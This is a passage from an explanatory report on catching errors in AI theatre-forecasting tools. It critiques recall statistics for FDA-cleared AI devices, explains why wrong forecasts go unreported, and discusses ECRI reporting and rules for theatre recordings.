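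### What recalls can reveal

Recalls are better documented than individual reports, but they are easy to misread. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with its recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. They report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which they describe as about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). That route requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial.

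*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which supplied the comparison, found that 10.7% of 28,246 devices had a recall. Only 6.3% of the AI devices did, so the comparison does not mean that AI devices are twice as likely to be faulty. The share of AI devices that had a recall in their first year was 3.4%, not 43%.

The devices being compared were also observed for different lengths of time. Dubin and colleagues followed devices for between 2 and 12 years, whereas many AI devices were new when Lee and colleagues searched the database in November 2024. If the risk of recall is low and constant, half the recalls will fall in the first year when devices are followed for two years, but only a tenth will when they are followed for ten. A younger group will therefore have a larger share of early recalls even if its devices are no worse. A fair test would compare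 AI devices with others of the same age and specialty. Specialty matters because Dubin and colleagues found that radiology devices had more recalls than average.

The two studies also counted recalls differently. Lee and colleagues counted each combination of recall number and device separately, so one fault could produce several recalls, while Dubin and colleagues counted all recalls of a device on the same date as one. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures for AI devices.

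Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for age, specialty and type of company. This is an association, and missing validation may just be a sign of a less careful manufacturer. But it is a good reason for a buyer to ask for the validation study, and to monitor the device more closely if there is none.

A hospital cannot rely on recalls to learn that a forecast has deteriorated. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so faults corrected by those updates would not appear in their figures. Even after a recall, the correction can take years. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

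### Why wrong forecasts go unreported

Incident forms usually record what went wrong for the patient or the team, and a wrong forecast can cause problems that also happen without AI. The examples below are invented.

| What staff would write on the form | What the forecast log would add |
|---|---|
| "Stapler not ready, nurse out of the room" | The display had predicted another instrument, and the nurse had gone to fetch it |
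| "Next patient called late, theatre idle for 20 minutes" | The predicted finishing time was 18 minutes too late |
| "Patient moved, muscle relaxant reversed early" | The screen showed 10 minutes left when 25 remained |

Without the log, each form describes a mistake by a nurse, a coordinator or an anaesthetist. They may also blame themselves, because they made the final decision. By the time anyone fills in the form, the forecast has disappeared from the screen and perhaps nobody remembers it.

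Reports about AI devices in general show the same difficulty. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 (about 8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others probably had nothing to do with software, but some of the people reporting may not have known that software was involved. Manufacturers can also attribute a problem to the user. After at least 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the reports. The company told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm.

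Even serious cases can take years to reach a public record of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database created its entries for the two TruDi strokes in March and June 2026, after the Reuters investigation and at least three years after each operation.

It would help if the hospital's incident form also recorded whether a forecast was on display and whether anyone acted on it. Software can search the log for operations in which the outcome fell outside the forecast range soon after someone acted on the forecast. A reviewer then asks the team about those cases within a day or two, while they still remember them. This finds errors that staff never recognised as incidents.

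### Outside reporting and theatre recordings

A hospital that sees a fault only once may take it for bad luck, so pooling reports from several hospitals makes patterns easier to spot. In 2026 ECRI, a US patient-safety charity, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Reporting to ECRI does not replace any report required by law.

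ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. They most often encountered tools that write clinical notes, so the survey gives no error rate for theatre forecasts. But if a third of respondents are unsure whether they have seen an AI error, a low number of reports is poor evidence that a system is safe. A useful report on a forecast would include the system's version, what the screen showed, what staff did and when the event happened.

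A culture of blame is another obstacle. ECRI warns that it discourages staff from raising concerns, as 24x7 reports. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats* reproduces ECRI's annual list of concerns, in which a culture of blame ranks eighth and failure to recognise and report harm ranks fifth.

A reviewer can use theatre recordings to check details that a form cannot establish, such as whether the nurse left before or after the prompt appeared, whether bleeding was already visible and whether anyone questioned the forecast. Reviewing every recording as closely as the observers in the Buffalo study did would take too long, so a hospital could review the operations that the log flags and a small random sample of the rest. The random sample could reveal kinds of failure that nobody anticipated and that the log therefore does not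 flag.

Staff have good reasons to worry about being recorded. A camera that records a wrong forecast also records arguments, slips and slow work, and managers could use the footage to discipline people. Lawyers may ask for it after an injury. Even the log can be used for surveillance, because analysing forecast errors by surgeon also shows who is slower than the model predicts.

If staff expect punishment, they may switch the system off during difficult operations or stop talking openly, which would make the recordings less useful for the operations the hospital most needs to review. The hospital should agree rules with staff before recording starts. It could delete routine recordings after 30 days and keep those of flagged operations until the review ends or for as long as the law requires. The safety team could hold the key that links recordings to surgeons' names, and managers would see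 only totals. The rules should also bar using recordings for appraisal or routine discipline, with a narrow exception for deliberate harm. The hospital should not promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over a recording.
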